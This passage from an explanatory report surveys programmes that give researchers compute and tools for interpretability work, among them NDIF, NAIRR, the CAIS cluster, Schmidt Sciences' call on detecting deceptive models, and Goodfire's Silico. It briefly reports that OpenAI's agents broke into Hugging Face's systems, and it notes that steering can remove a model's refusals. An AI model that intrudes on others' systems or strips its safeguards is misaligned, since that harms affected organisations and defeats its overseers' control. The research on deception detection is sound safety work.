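NDIF's hardware can't keep all of the largest models hot at once. In 2024, NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* named DeltaAI as the host system, but NDIF now lists machines on an NCSA system called Delta. It lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six older machines with four A40s each. The eight H200s have about 1,130 GB of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at two bytes per weight, and DeepSeek R1 would need another 671 GB even at one byte per weight.

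Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit on the H200 machine even when compressed to four bits. The four models on the 2026 list all came out in January 2025 or earlier. NDIF's founders had argued from their survey of 184 papers that researchers were studying outdated models. Their own service now lags behind the best open-weight models too, though it operates at a much larger scale than most academics could manage alone.

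### Training for newcomers

The grant also pays for a training programme, which NDIF develops with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges. The award record describes online modules, course materials and in-person workshops across the United States. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* adds that students who attend will become "a network of experts" who can help colleagues at their own institutions. This could partly make up for the shortage of supervision, which computing time does not address. But students who learn to run a patching experiment at a workshop may still need help choosing which experiments are worth running.

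NDIF also released a public test version of Workbench, a website for running experiments without writing code, in October 2025. It may help teachers and people from other disciplines more than aspiring interpretability researchers, who can now get a coding agent to write NNsight code for them.

The project has also looked for users outside computer science. A poster for neuroscientists, titled *NDIF*, compares interventions on a model's activations to lesion studies, in which researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. The poster mentions work with NDIF on how models represent concepts across languages, process sentences and reason about other people's beliefs.

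The workshops' attendance figures don't seem to be public, nor do any records of whether participants went on to do research. Membership of the 63-university network is also a poor measure of how widely NDIF is used, because a university can belong without anyone there using it.

### How much research has come out of it

On its home page in mid-2026, NDIF credited the service and NNsight with more than 110 published papers. Its "Research Using NDIF" page gave a count of only 32 that spring. A few months of growth are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

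More likely, the larger number includes people who used the NNsight library on their own GPUs. Their papers show that the software is useful, but not whether free computing is. Some papers may have used neither tool. NDIF has a program that searches for papers "citing or using" its tools, though it is unclear whether the figure of 110 comes from this search. The smaller number could also be too low, since NDIF asks researchers to email when they publish, and some will forget.

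Neither count distinguishes papers by newcomers from papers by laboratories that had studied model internals for years. NDIF also claims users at more than 100 universities and laboratories, but doesn't explain how it counted them or say how many had published on model internals before. So there is good evidence that researchers use NDIF's tools, but no direct evidence yet that the service has brought new people into the field.

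### The European pilot

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of a smaller European version at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which used NDIF's software and advice from its team. The pilot ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025 on a server with eight 48 GB GPUs. There were 29 applicants, and the organisers chose 16, from seven countries.

The pilot was meant to lower barriers to access, but its selection criteria favoured people already in the field. The organisers advertised to active interpretability researchers and chose participants partly for their "demonstrable expertise in interpretability" and their need for a lot of computing power. This was a sensible way to test the technology with only eight GPUs, but the pilot could therefore show very little about newcomers.

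The participants mostly used the small models. They had access to a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights but used it only occasionally, and spent more time on an 8-billion-weight model and on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights and runs on a laptop. This supports the suspicion that researchers often choose small models for reasons other than a lack of hardware. The evidence is weak because people tend to start with something simple in a six-week trial, and models that spanned several GPUs sometimes crashed.

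Running the service was harder than the benchmarks might suggest:

- Two models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2 small occupied a 48 GB card by itself. The 8-billion-weight model took two and the 70-billion-weight model took five, which used up the whole server.
- Some participants waited up to 30 minutes to download activations.
- Models occasionally froze or interrupted an experiment. Traffic reached more than 700 requests a day near the end of the pilot, and errors appeared under the heavy load.
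- A second installation, on a supercomputer at another German university, needed substantial changes. The centre didn't allow the software that NDIF uses to package its programs, and it gave out machines for limited periods, whereas a shared model has to stay on all the time.

The last problem matters to any sponsor that offers supercomputer hours. Even if a researcher wins a large allocation, the centre's rules may prevent them from using it to set up a shared service like NDIF.

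Participants rated the introduction and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. About half of those who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants responded. These proportions would fit just six people, and those who responded may well have been the most satisfied. The organisers have kept the server running for selected users and were seeking more hardware and funding.

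### Closed models and structured access

NDIF's biggest limitation is that it offers no closed models. When NDIF launched, Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* explained that ChatGPT and Gemini would not be available because their developers had not opened them to outside research.

The compromise usually proposed is structured access, in which a developer keeps the weights but lets outsiders do more than send and receive text. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) credits the idea of a structured access API to a 2023 analysis of AI research methods by Bucknall and Trager. It also cites a 2024 survey by Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, on the kinds of safety research that text-only access holds back.

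Bau presents NNsight as a way to put the idea into practice. Researchers would send their intervention graphs to a closed model and get back the saved results, as they now do with Llama. Bau argues that this would also be safer than releasing the weights, because a developer can update or withdraw a hosted model but can't recall one that people have downloaded. For example, after the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion released its weights, users produced child sexual abuse material with the model, and the developer had no practical way to stop them.

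Developers would worry that someone could use the service to steal the weights. Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the server. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 GB at two bytes per weight. If all users together could download only 10 GB a day, copying the model would take at least 200 days, which would give the operator plenty of time to notice.

Such a limit would also restrict legitimate research. Saving the activations from every layer in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment would use up four days of the whole service's allowance. Bau expects researchers to do nearly all their analysis on the server and download very little. NNsight makes this possible, but the half-hour downloads in the European pilot suggest that researchers don't always work that way.

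Limits on downloads would not address every risk either. Someone who can steer a model might be able to switch off its refusal to help with dangerous requests, and a competitor might use its activations to imitate it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues themselves warn that greater transparency could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. A developer could reduce these risks by vetting users, but it would then be selecting who gets access, which NDIF's open registration avoids.

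Bau also suggests that a neutral organisation could host closed models. Companies that adapt a model to their own needs may not want to show their data to its developer, which could become a competitor, and the developer wouldn't want to give a rival the model's weights. NSF's service would be the first neutral host.

NDIF lists no closed models, so their developers do not appear to have taken up the offer. OpenAI and Anthropic still offer outside researchers text-only credits.

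## Schmidt Sciences, the CAIS cluster and the NAIRR pilot

NDIF's users can study only the models it hosts. Three other programmes give researchers money or computing time and let them choose their own models and software. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offers money or computing resources for interpretability research. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, runs a free computing cluster for AI safety research. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads, provides time on public supercomputers and access to donated commercial services for almost any research that involves AI.

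### Schmidt Sciences' call on deceptive behaviour

In spring 2026, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for interpretability projects costing $300,000 to $1 million and lasting one to three years. Applications closed on 26 May, and Schmidt planned to notify applicants that summer. It calls the programme a pilot and may invest much more if the first projects make progress.

Applicants describe how much computing they need and choose either money to pay for it or time on Schmidt's own machines. According to an AI-generated listing on the Effective Altruism website, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, grantees also get software engineering help and API credits. The engineering help could be especially useful to a group that has never split a model across several GPUs.

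Schmidt allows at most 10% for indirect costs, which leaves at least $270,000 of the smallest award for research. At the earlier estimate of $4,000 a month per person and $2 an hour per GPU, that would pay one student for three years and rent eight GPUs for almost eleven months. A university that normally charges more for indirect costs has to cover the difference or turn down the grant.

The money is only for research on deceptive behaviour in language models. Schmidt defines this as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. The definition also covers misleading confidence, leaving out information the user needs, and tampering with evidence. If a model answers that the capital of Texas is Houston, the text alone doesn't show whether it made a mistake or internally represented Austin as correct. A researcher could train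 a probe to tell the two cases apart, and then try steering the model towards the true answer. Schmidt considers probes the best current method for detecting deception, but notes that no detector yet works for every kind.

Grantees also have to show that looking inside the model was worthwhile. Schmidt wants tools that outperform methods with no access to the weights, and some of those methods work well. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, for example, built a lie detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie. The Center for AI Safety, whose cluster supported the work, calls the detector highly accurate and surprisingly general. Schmidt will also fund negative results, such as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering.

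Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a competition in which "blue teams" must find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. This is harder than most tests, because researchers who build a detector often choose the examples of deception themselves.

The focus on deception rules out much of interpretability. A study of how a model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas would not qualify. Nor would a better sparse autoencoder (SAE), unless the researcher tested whether it helped to detect or correct deception. Some of the excluded work might have fitted Schmidt's other 2026 call, on the science of trustworthy AI. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI* lists awards of up to $5 million for that call.

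Researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. Schmidt did not require previous work on model internals, but its reviewers consider the team's technical expertise. Because of the $300,000 minimum, a student seeking a first grant to try out an idea for three months would have to propose something far larger or join a professor's application.

### The CAIS cluster

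The CAIS cluster has 256 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, which together could hold even Kimi K3.1 Pro at two bytes per weight. CAIS has a user support team and keeps copies of common open-weight models on the cluster, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Users still have to write and run their own experiments.

Getting access is the main difficulty. In September 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was taking new outside applications only from researchers who already had a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety. Its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed to everyone and carried a note that the scheme was "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited. Under those rules, a newcomer would have had to win a large grant first or work with someone who had.

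Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* explains how CAIS allocates use of its cluster. Staff approve each project, usually for one or two four-month periods, and the project's leader can add up to four collaborators without further permission. Full projects have no limit on GPU-hours, but scheduling software queues all jobs and gives lower priority to those that need many GPUs. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run, and waits can get much longer before conference deadlines.

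These rules suit some interpretability experiments better than others. Probing a small model takes little computing and should get through the queue quickly. Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking in only six hours, but it used 80 GPUs, equal to almost a third of the CAIS cluster. The 48-hour limit also makes it hard to keep a large model loaded for a team to use whenever it likes, as NDIF's users can.

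People on training programmes and other early-career researchers can get limited access to certain CAIS machines. But when a team asks for more time, CAIS considers what the team has already produced on the cluster, which favours groups that publish quickly.

Interpretability seems to be a small part of the cluster's work. Of the roughly 50 supported projects on the CAIS website, at least five study how language models compute their outputs. Three of these come from David Bau's group, and Neel Nanda, another well-known interpretability researcher, co-wrote a fourth. The supervisors on these papers already worked in the field, though some of their students may have been new to it. All 16 researchers whom CAIS features are professors. The project list is only a rough guide, since one paper that won an award at a 2023 conference is still listed as "under review".

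### Applying to NAIRR

NAIRR is open to many more people. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists US universities, nonprofits, government agencies, and small companies with federal grants as eligible. Most of the machines are open to non-citizens who work in the United States. NAIRR's first research priority includes interpretability. Applicants need an institutional email address, which may exclude researchers who work alone.

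*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) reports that the federally supported systems had about 1,360 H100s and similar GPUs, shared with other scientists. Companies had donated cloud computing, software and API credits, but the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds were "on pause". As explained earlier, the credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models don't help with interpretability experiments on those models.

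A full application is at most three pages long. It describes the research, estimates the computing and storage needed, and explains why the team can do the work. At least two reviewers assess the request, and a committee that includes the machines' operators matches successful projects to systems. Applicants hear within three months, and successful ones get their accounts one to three weeks later. They have a year to use their computing time.

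The estimate takes the most skill. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, give an example of a weak one. The applicant wants 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours, but mentions only earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours, and never explains how many such experiments the project involves. A good estimate starts from the measured cost of one run and multiplies it by the number of runs. (The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. An example that Michael and Middelkoop label "excellent" prices its API use at $1,335 a month, when the quantities and prices it gives come to $1,375.)

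Someone who wanted to repeat Goodfire's experiment could request 480 GPU-hours and 33 terabytes of storage for each layer, but few newcomers would know such figures before running anything. They can work them out through NAIRR's Start-Up track, added in 2025, which lets them use one system for up to three months. Applicants fill in an online form, with an optional one-page document, and get a decision within two weeks. The track is probably the most useful part of NAIRR for newcomers, because it can give them the test results and some of the experience that reviewers of a full application expect.

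### Demand, results and present status

By April 2025, NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). That is slightly over half, though some of the other requests may not have been reviewed yet.

The shortage looks worse when measured in hours. OpenMined, a nonprofit that supplies privacy software to NAIRR, reports in *One Year In* that applicants asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours in about the first year. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that projects had received about 3.3 million hours. Dividing one figure by the other would be misleading because CSET made its estimate earlier, covered only the first systems, and mixed GPU-hours with hours on whole machines that contain several GPUs. Applicants also have little reason to ask for less than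 they might need, since the time is free.

The supply has also changed a lot. The Summit supercomputer provided 87.5% of the capacity that CSET counted, and its operators planned to shut it down in October 2024. At a public information session in January 2026, NSF official Ellen Zegura said the agency could not afford the most powerful computing and would aim for "one level down", according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. Less powerful computing may be enough for much interpretability research, because running a model takes far less computing than training one.

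According to OpenMined, 69% of requests came from R1 universities, the US category for the highest research activity. Other universities and colleges made 22% of requests and nonprofits 5%. These figures don't show how many newcomers to interpretability NAIRR supports, because they cover requests rather than awards and an R1 university can be new to the field.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by early 2026. By September, NSF counted more than 800 research projects. Of the five projects that NSF highlights, one uses AI to identify crop pests and another uses it to plan cancer treatment. The other three study AI systems, but only one of them, NDIF, is about model internals. NAIRR publishes each project's leader, institution, title and abstract, so someone could count the interpretability projects and check what their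 leaders had published before.

NSF (2025) planned to evaluate the pilot using interviews, documents and descriptive statistics, but did not mention comparing recipients with unsuccessful applicants. Such an evaluation could show what researchers did with their computing time, but not what they would have done without it. NSF also planned to examine only one of three candidate topic areas, which included trustworthy AI.

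The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF is turning it into a lasting service. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a new operations centre at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, for which NSF is paying $35 million over five years. The centre will run a single website for applications and provide support and training. Congress has still not established NAIRR in law (MeriTalk, *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*), so its longer-term future depends on NSF's budget and priorities.

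### What each programme costs the applicant

| Programme | What the researcher gets | Application | Main skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 to $1 million, with cash or machines for computing | Research proposal, budget and timeline | Designing and running a project on deception for one to three years |
| CAIS cluster | GPU time, usually for four or eight months | Project proposal, plus a Schmidt grant under the 2025 rules | Running jobs on a shared cluster |
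| NAIRR Start-Up | Up to three months on one system | Online form and optional page | Setting up and testing the software |
| NAIRR full request | Up to a year of computing | Three pages | Estimating computing needs from earlier runs |

A three-page NAIRR request may require weeks of test runs, and the researcher then has to learn how each system handles software, storage and queues. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes applicants facing delays and rejections "without clear recourse" in the first year, followed by significant improvements in the second. It concludes that researchers need hands-on help as well as a list of machines.

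Coding agents should reduce the skill required for all of these programmes. An agent can write the scripts that submit jobs to a cluster and use the timings from a few test runs to estimate how much compute a project needs. Schmidt, CAIS and NAIRR also consider an applicant's track record, which an agent can't provide.

### Cash or computing time

Researchers without a salary need cash for living expenses, which GPU-hours don't cover. Cash is also more flexible, because a researcher can spend it on hiring a student as well as on renting GPUs. By the earlier estimate, people cost more than machines in an ordinary project. A year's pay also gives a newcomer time to learn the methods and recover from a failed first experiment, whereas a three-month GPU allocation may run out while they are still fixing their code.

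Funding for students may also be shrinking in the United States. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports that NSF cut the expected number of new graduate fellowships from nearly 2,600 to 1,500. Granted, which sells software for writing grant applications, argues that the government is funding computing while neglecting people. Extra computing time on NAIRR would not replace a lost stipend, though it is unclear how many interpretability students the cut will affect, because the fellowships cover many sciences.

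The case for granting computing time is strongest for people who already have an income. A doctoral student with a stipend, for example, may need only a suitable GPU. Sponsors can also support more people this way. At the same assumed prices, $300,000 would pay six people for a year or give fifty people four GPUs each for a month. A sponsor that makes fifty small awards can take more chances on unknown applicants than one that makes a single large award, which has good reason to choose a safe team.

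The fifty small awards might achieve little, however. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey already had four GPUs for days at a time, so a month with four more would not open up many new questions. An award would matter much more to a student at a small college with no GPUs. Anyone studying the largest models needs far more than four GPUs, and the computing can easily cost more than funding a student.

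Some sponsors provide both money and computing. Anthropic's safety fellowship offers about $60,000 of computing over four months, plus a stipend that Granted lists as £2,310 a week for fellows in Britain. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the computing budget would keep ten GPUs running continuously for the four months. NSF is trying a different combination in its $100 million programme of regional AI hubs, where it will pay for coordination, workforce development and faculty training, while states, universities, companies and philanthropists help provide the machines.

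Cash therefore looks better for newcomers who would otherwise need another job, and computing for those who already have a salary and a supervisor. But a sponsor that pays for a student doesn't necessarily bring a newcomer into the field. A professor who wins a Schmidt grant can hire a student who has never studied model internals, or one who has already published on them and will get results sooner.

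## Goodfire's Silico research grants

In summer 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire announced grants of access to Silico, its paid service whose AI agents plan experiments, write and run the code, and report the results. Schmidt Sciences, CAIS and NAIRR supply money or computing power and leave researchers to do the experiments. Because Silico does much of this work, Goodfire's grants could help people who have good research questions but little engineering skill.

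### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire launched its first hosted service, Ember, in December 2024. Users could read and change the features of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire ran the models and had already trained the SAEs that picked out the features, so users didn't need their own GPUs. They could also describe the behaviour they wanted in a short prompt, and a tool called Auto Steer would look for suitable features and set how strongly to change them.

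Goodfire also built a simple decision tree that predicted the sentiment of financial texts from three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The tree was right 75% of the time.

According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company removed from Ember the SAE features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could request access by email, and Goodfire considered each request. Removing these features was a sensible precaution for a public service, but safety researchers often want to study them.

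Ember also had the weaknesses of SAEs. Users often found that gentle steering did nothing and strong steering produced gibberish. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, explained why on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in summer 2026. An SAE treats each feature as a single direction that can be stronger or weaker, but models represent many ideas as more complicated shapes. The days of the week, for example, form a circle. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday cuts across the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day, so this produces activations unlike the model's normal ones. Steering along the curve works much better. Goodfire has since developed an alternative to the SAE that describes each feature with several numbers instead of one.

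Researchers who use a hosted service also depend on the company to keep it running. In April 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A* described Ember as the company's flagship platform. A little over a year later, Goodfire was promoting Silico. Because Goodfire had released its SAEs for both Llama models, researchers can repeat many Ember experiments outside the platform if they run the models themselves.

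Silico began as an internal tool, and Goodfire decided to sell it after seeing how much it sped up the company's research. The early version seems to have been meant for businesses. The form *Request early access to Silico* requires a company name, and *Build AI models the way you write software* invites companies that train or fine-tune models to get in touch. The later subscription is also open to individuals.

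### What a subscription includes and costs

A Silico user asks a question, and the agents suggest explanations, test them and assemble the evidence. Balsam compares the user to a professor with a hundred graduate students. The agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and follow instructions that Goodfire's researchers wrote by hand. Goodfire also provides software for training and studying models with more than a trillion weights. Balsam says very few other organisations have such software. Individuals download a macOS application, according to the research firm Verdantix, and companies can install Silico on their own infrastructure.

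The subscription costs $1,000 a month and includes credits for agents and GPU time, which Goodfire refills every week. Balsam estimated that the credits would cover five to ten autonomous experiments a week, depending on the experiments' size, and hoped to double that within a month or two. Subscribers can also connect their own machines. Goodfire doesn't charge for computing on those, so the credits cover more experiments.

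Silico was half price for the first two months, so a lab that subscribed at launch would pay $11,000 in the first year and $12,000 a year after that. That price may cover only one person. The Cognitive Revolution lists the enterprise price as $1,000 per seat, which would bring the first-year cost for a four-person lab to $44,000. At the full price and Balsam's estimated rate, each experiment would cost between $23 and $46.

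Balsam did not say how many GPU-hours the credits would buy. If they are worth roughly what the subscriber pays, they come to about $230 a week. At the earlier assumption of two dollars per GPU-hour, that would buy 115 GPU-hours, with nothing left for the agents. This is plenty for many experiments on an 8-billion-weight model, but it would run the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on eighteen GPUs for only about six hours. The 480 GPU-hours that Goodfire spent collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking would use about a month's credits.

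The credits may be worth more than this, since Balsam called the pool generous and said Goodfire wasn't making significant money at this price. Even so, a lab doing extended work on the largest models will probably need its own GPUs or a separate computing grant.

Silico is much cheaper than hiring Goodfire's staff, whose research projects for companies can cost more than $1 million. It also costs a quarter of the $4,000 a month assumed earlier for a researcher's pay. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, likened Silico to a researcher paid $30,000 a month, based on a study's estimate that AI work costs about 3% as much as human work. But his comparison assumes that the agents' experiments are as good as the researcher's.

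### The grants

Balsam said that researchers, particularly those in AI safety or the life sciences, could apply for grants of "extended access" to Silico "for at least some period of time". Goodfire expected to be generous but was still working out many of the details. Labenz described the grants and special prices for safety researchers as coming soon, so the programme had probably barely started.

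Goodfire does not seem to have published an application page, selection criteria or a list of awards, so it is unclear how long a grant lasts, how much GPU time it includes, or whether applicants need to have worked on model internals before. There is also no public record yet of what grantees have done with their access.

Six months of Silico would be worth $6,000 at the normal price, more than the $1,000 in credits that OpenAI offers academics but far less than the $60,000 of computing in Anthropic's fellowship. For someone who has never run a large model, six months with Silico might be more useful than $6,000 of GPU time, because Silico's agents can do the engineering. As Balsam described it, the grant would not pay for living expenses.

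The life-science grants may bring in more newcomers than the safety grants. Many AI safety researchers who apply will probably have studied model internals before, whereas most biologists won't have. Biologists would also have interesting work to do. Goodfire and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, studied Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and found that it had learnt the evolutionary relationships between species. Goodfire has also used steering to control the shape of proteins designed by another model. A biologist who used a grant for similar work would count as a newcomer, even if they cared more about the proteins than about how AI models work.

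Safety researchers may have more trouble with Silico's restrictions. Goodfire uses AI judges and activation monitors to look for misuse, and it wants to speak to anyone who plans to use Silico for cybersecurity. It lets users remove an 8-billion-weight model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, since a model that small can do little damage. It would not allow the same experiment on a highly capable model with trillions of weights. Balsam acknowledged that it is hard to block dangerous work without also blocking legitimate science. A safety grant might therefore need to include special permissions as well as credits.

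Goodfire has also offered outsiders a more traditional route into the field. Its *Fellowship Fall 25* describes a three-month programme that matched each fellow with a senior researcher and required a paper, product or piece of infrastructure by the end. Fellows got supervision that many newcomers lack, but Goodfire expected them to "hit the ground running", which would be difficult for a complete beginner. Goodfire can give many more people access to Silico because they don't each need a senior researcher.

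### Can an agent replace research experience?

Like Tan, Balsam thinks agents are well suited to interpretability, partly because large models are too complicated for any person to keep in mind at once. Agents can investigate many parts of a model in parallel and combine what they find.

Someone who can't program could ask Silico to run the Dallas experiment on Llama. Its agents could load the model and write the patching code. They would also have to choose the comparison prompt, which layers and tokens to patch, and how to measure success, and the user might not realise how much these choices matter.

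For example, an agent that restored activations but never disrupted them could wrongly dismiss two components that work together. An experienced researcher might notice the missing experiment, but a beginner could read every line of the agent's code and still not spot the problem.

Goodfire has tried to make the agents' work easy to check. Users can open the code behind a result and follow the evidence back through each stage of the experiment. It is less clear whether they can read the instructions that tell the agents how to do research, since Balsam didn't answer directly when Labenz asked. Goodfire also switches between AI models depending on which it thinks is best for a task, so the same question might lead to a different experiment a few months later. Other researchers could still rerun the original code if the user shared it.

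Balsam thinks people still need expertise to work with agents. An agent can be brilliant at a problem and still miss a detail that invalidates the result, so people need to know when to push back or give up on an idea. Skilled users also get more out of agents than unskilled ones. If so, Silico may help newcomers but still widen the gap between them and experts.

An investigation at OpenAI illustrates how hard it can be to rely on agents' work. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The three outside researchers who investigated had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Reviewing an incident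 is different from running patching experiments, and nothing suggests that the researchers used Silico. But if experienced investigators struggled with agents' reports, beginners probably will too.

The evidence that Silico's agents do good research comes mainly from Goodfire's own staff. At a one-day internal hackathon, staff used Silico to build several systems that Balsam called state of the art in narrow areas, including one that detects biological risks in protein models. One employee invented a way to extract features. These results are impressive for one day, but the people steering the agents were already experts.

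Balsam also said that users consistently praise Silico's "research taste", its ability to ask good questions and choose the right experiments. Goodfire hoped to find ways to measure this. A useful test would give beginners the same questions, with some using Silico and others using an ordinary coding agent with NDIF. Experts could then judge the results without knowing which tool produced them. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so it is hard to tell how much difference the grants make. A researcher who would otherwise have used a coding agent and NDIF's free service might gain only a little from Silico, except when studying models too large for NDIF.

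Silico may be most helpful to beginners as a way to learn. Users can share their projects, and others can copy and adapt them. Balsam recommends that new users start by extending an existing example, then try a small experiment before attempting anything ambitious. Labenz, who planned to apply for a grant, expected to need such examples. Newcomers who follow a complete project, including its failed attempts, could learn things that published papers tend to leave out.

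### What outsiders have done with it

One outside project that Labenz described is Cameron Berg's study of introspection. Berg inserted concepts into models by altering their activations. The models apparently couldn't tell whether he had inserted a concept, but they could accurately identify it when he asked which concept it was.

The second result has a simpler explanation than models observing their own internal states. If a researcher amplifies a model's representation of bread, the model becomes more likely to mention bread in general, so it might answer "bread" when asked to name the inserted concept without having noticed anything unusual. The first question is a better test of introspection because the model has to detect the change itself, and the models failed it.

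The study shows that someone outside Goodfire can use the agents for research on model internals. It is weaker evidence that the agents bring new people into the field, because Berg was an early tester whose feedback helped shape Silico and had already discussed models' truthfulness and their reports of conscious experience on the podcast.

Other users have applied Silico to practical problems. One had a model that kept starting its answers with the same token because its training had gone wrong. The user found the cause and edited the weights to remove it, which restored varied answers without retraining the model. Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, is using Silico to reduce the memory a model needs while it processes text. Prime Intellect, another AI company, is using it to automate the later stages of training.

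These projects show that Silico is useful for much more than interpretability. That may be good for Goodfire's business, but it means the number of users or experiments is a poor measure of how much the grants widen the field. To measure that, Goodfire would need to record which grantees studied model internals and whether they had done so before.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. No Silico grant provides this kind of access, which is a rare exception to the text-only access that OpenAI gives most outside researchers.

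Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to monitor models during training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The researchers will have access to internal signals from the training process, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

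Critics questioned how independent the assessments would be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the actual programme as much more restrictive. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra interpretability work but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, because the project's main audience is OpenAI's staff. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not an independent audit.

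OpenAI and Goodfire had already discussed an acquisition. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. According to IT之家's summary of the report, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. The talks ended without a deal because Goodfire's leaders thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

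A takeover could have put the grants at risk, since a new owner might have kept Silico for its own researchers. Grantees can partly protect themselves by saving their code and data and using open-weight models they could run elsewhere. They would still lose the agents, and a newcomer who had relied on Silico for all the engineering might find it hard to continue.

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is a form of structured access, but OpenAI has so far given this access only to a few organisations it chose. A university researcher with a Silico grant can use some of the same tools as Goodfire's team at OpenAI, but only on models whose weights are available.

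## Thinking Machines' Tinker credits

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives researchers credits for Tinker, a service that lets them fine-tune open-weight models without running their own hardware. Researchers can't use Tinker to look at activations, but they can use it to make the fine-tuned models they need to study how training changes a model's internals. The company has published the full contract for its safety grants.

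Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, and it raised $2 billion within five months, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*. Its first product, Tinker, launched on 1 October 2025 as a free service, with charges to follow.

### How Tinker trains a model

Tinker uses a method called LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains small additions to them, called adapters. A single table of weights in a large model might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to that table as

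ΔW = (α/r)BA

where B has 8,192 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 8,192 columns, and α sets the strength of the change. If r (the "rank") is 32, B and A have 524,288 numbers between them, less than 1% of the original table. eWeek's *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* reports that LoRA also makes the service cheaper, because several training runs can share the same pool of machines.

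The researcher writes a short Python program on their own computer, which goes through these steps:

1. Choose a model and create an adapter for it.
2. Send a batch of training examples. Tinker runs the model on them, measures how far its predictions are from the desired text (the "loss"), and works out how to change the adapter to reduce the loss.
3. Tell Tinker to update the adapter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the rest of the examples.
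5. Save the adapter, and send prompts to the trained model to see how it behaves.

Tinker handles the GPUs, including for models that need dozens of them. The researcher keeps control of the data and the training method.

### Which internals researchers can see

Unlike an ordinary text service, Tinker lets researchers get the probability that a model gives to any token they choose, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *SamplingClient*. For the Dallas prompt, they could compare the probabilities of "Austin" and "Sacramento" before and after fine-tuning, even if the model's written answer stayed the same.

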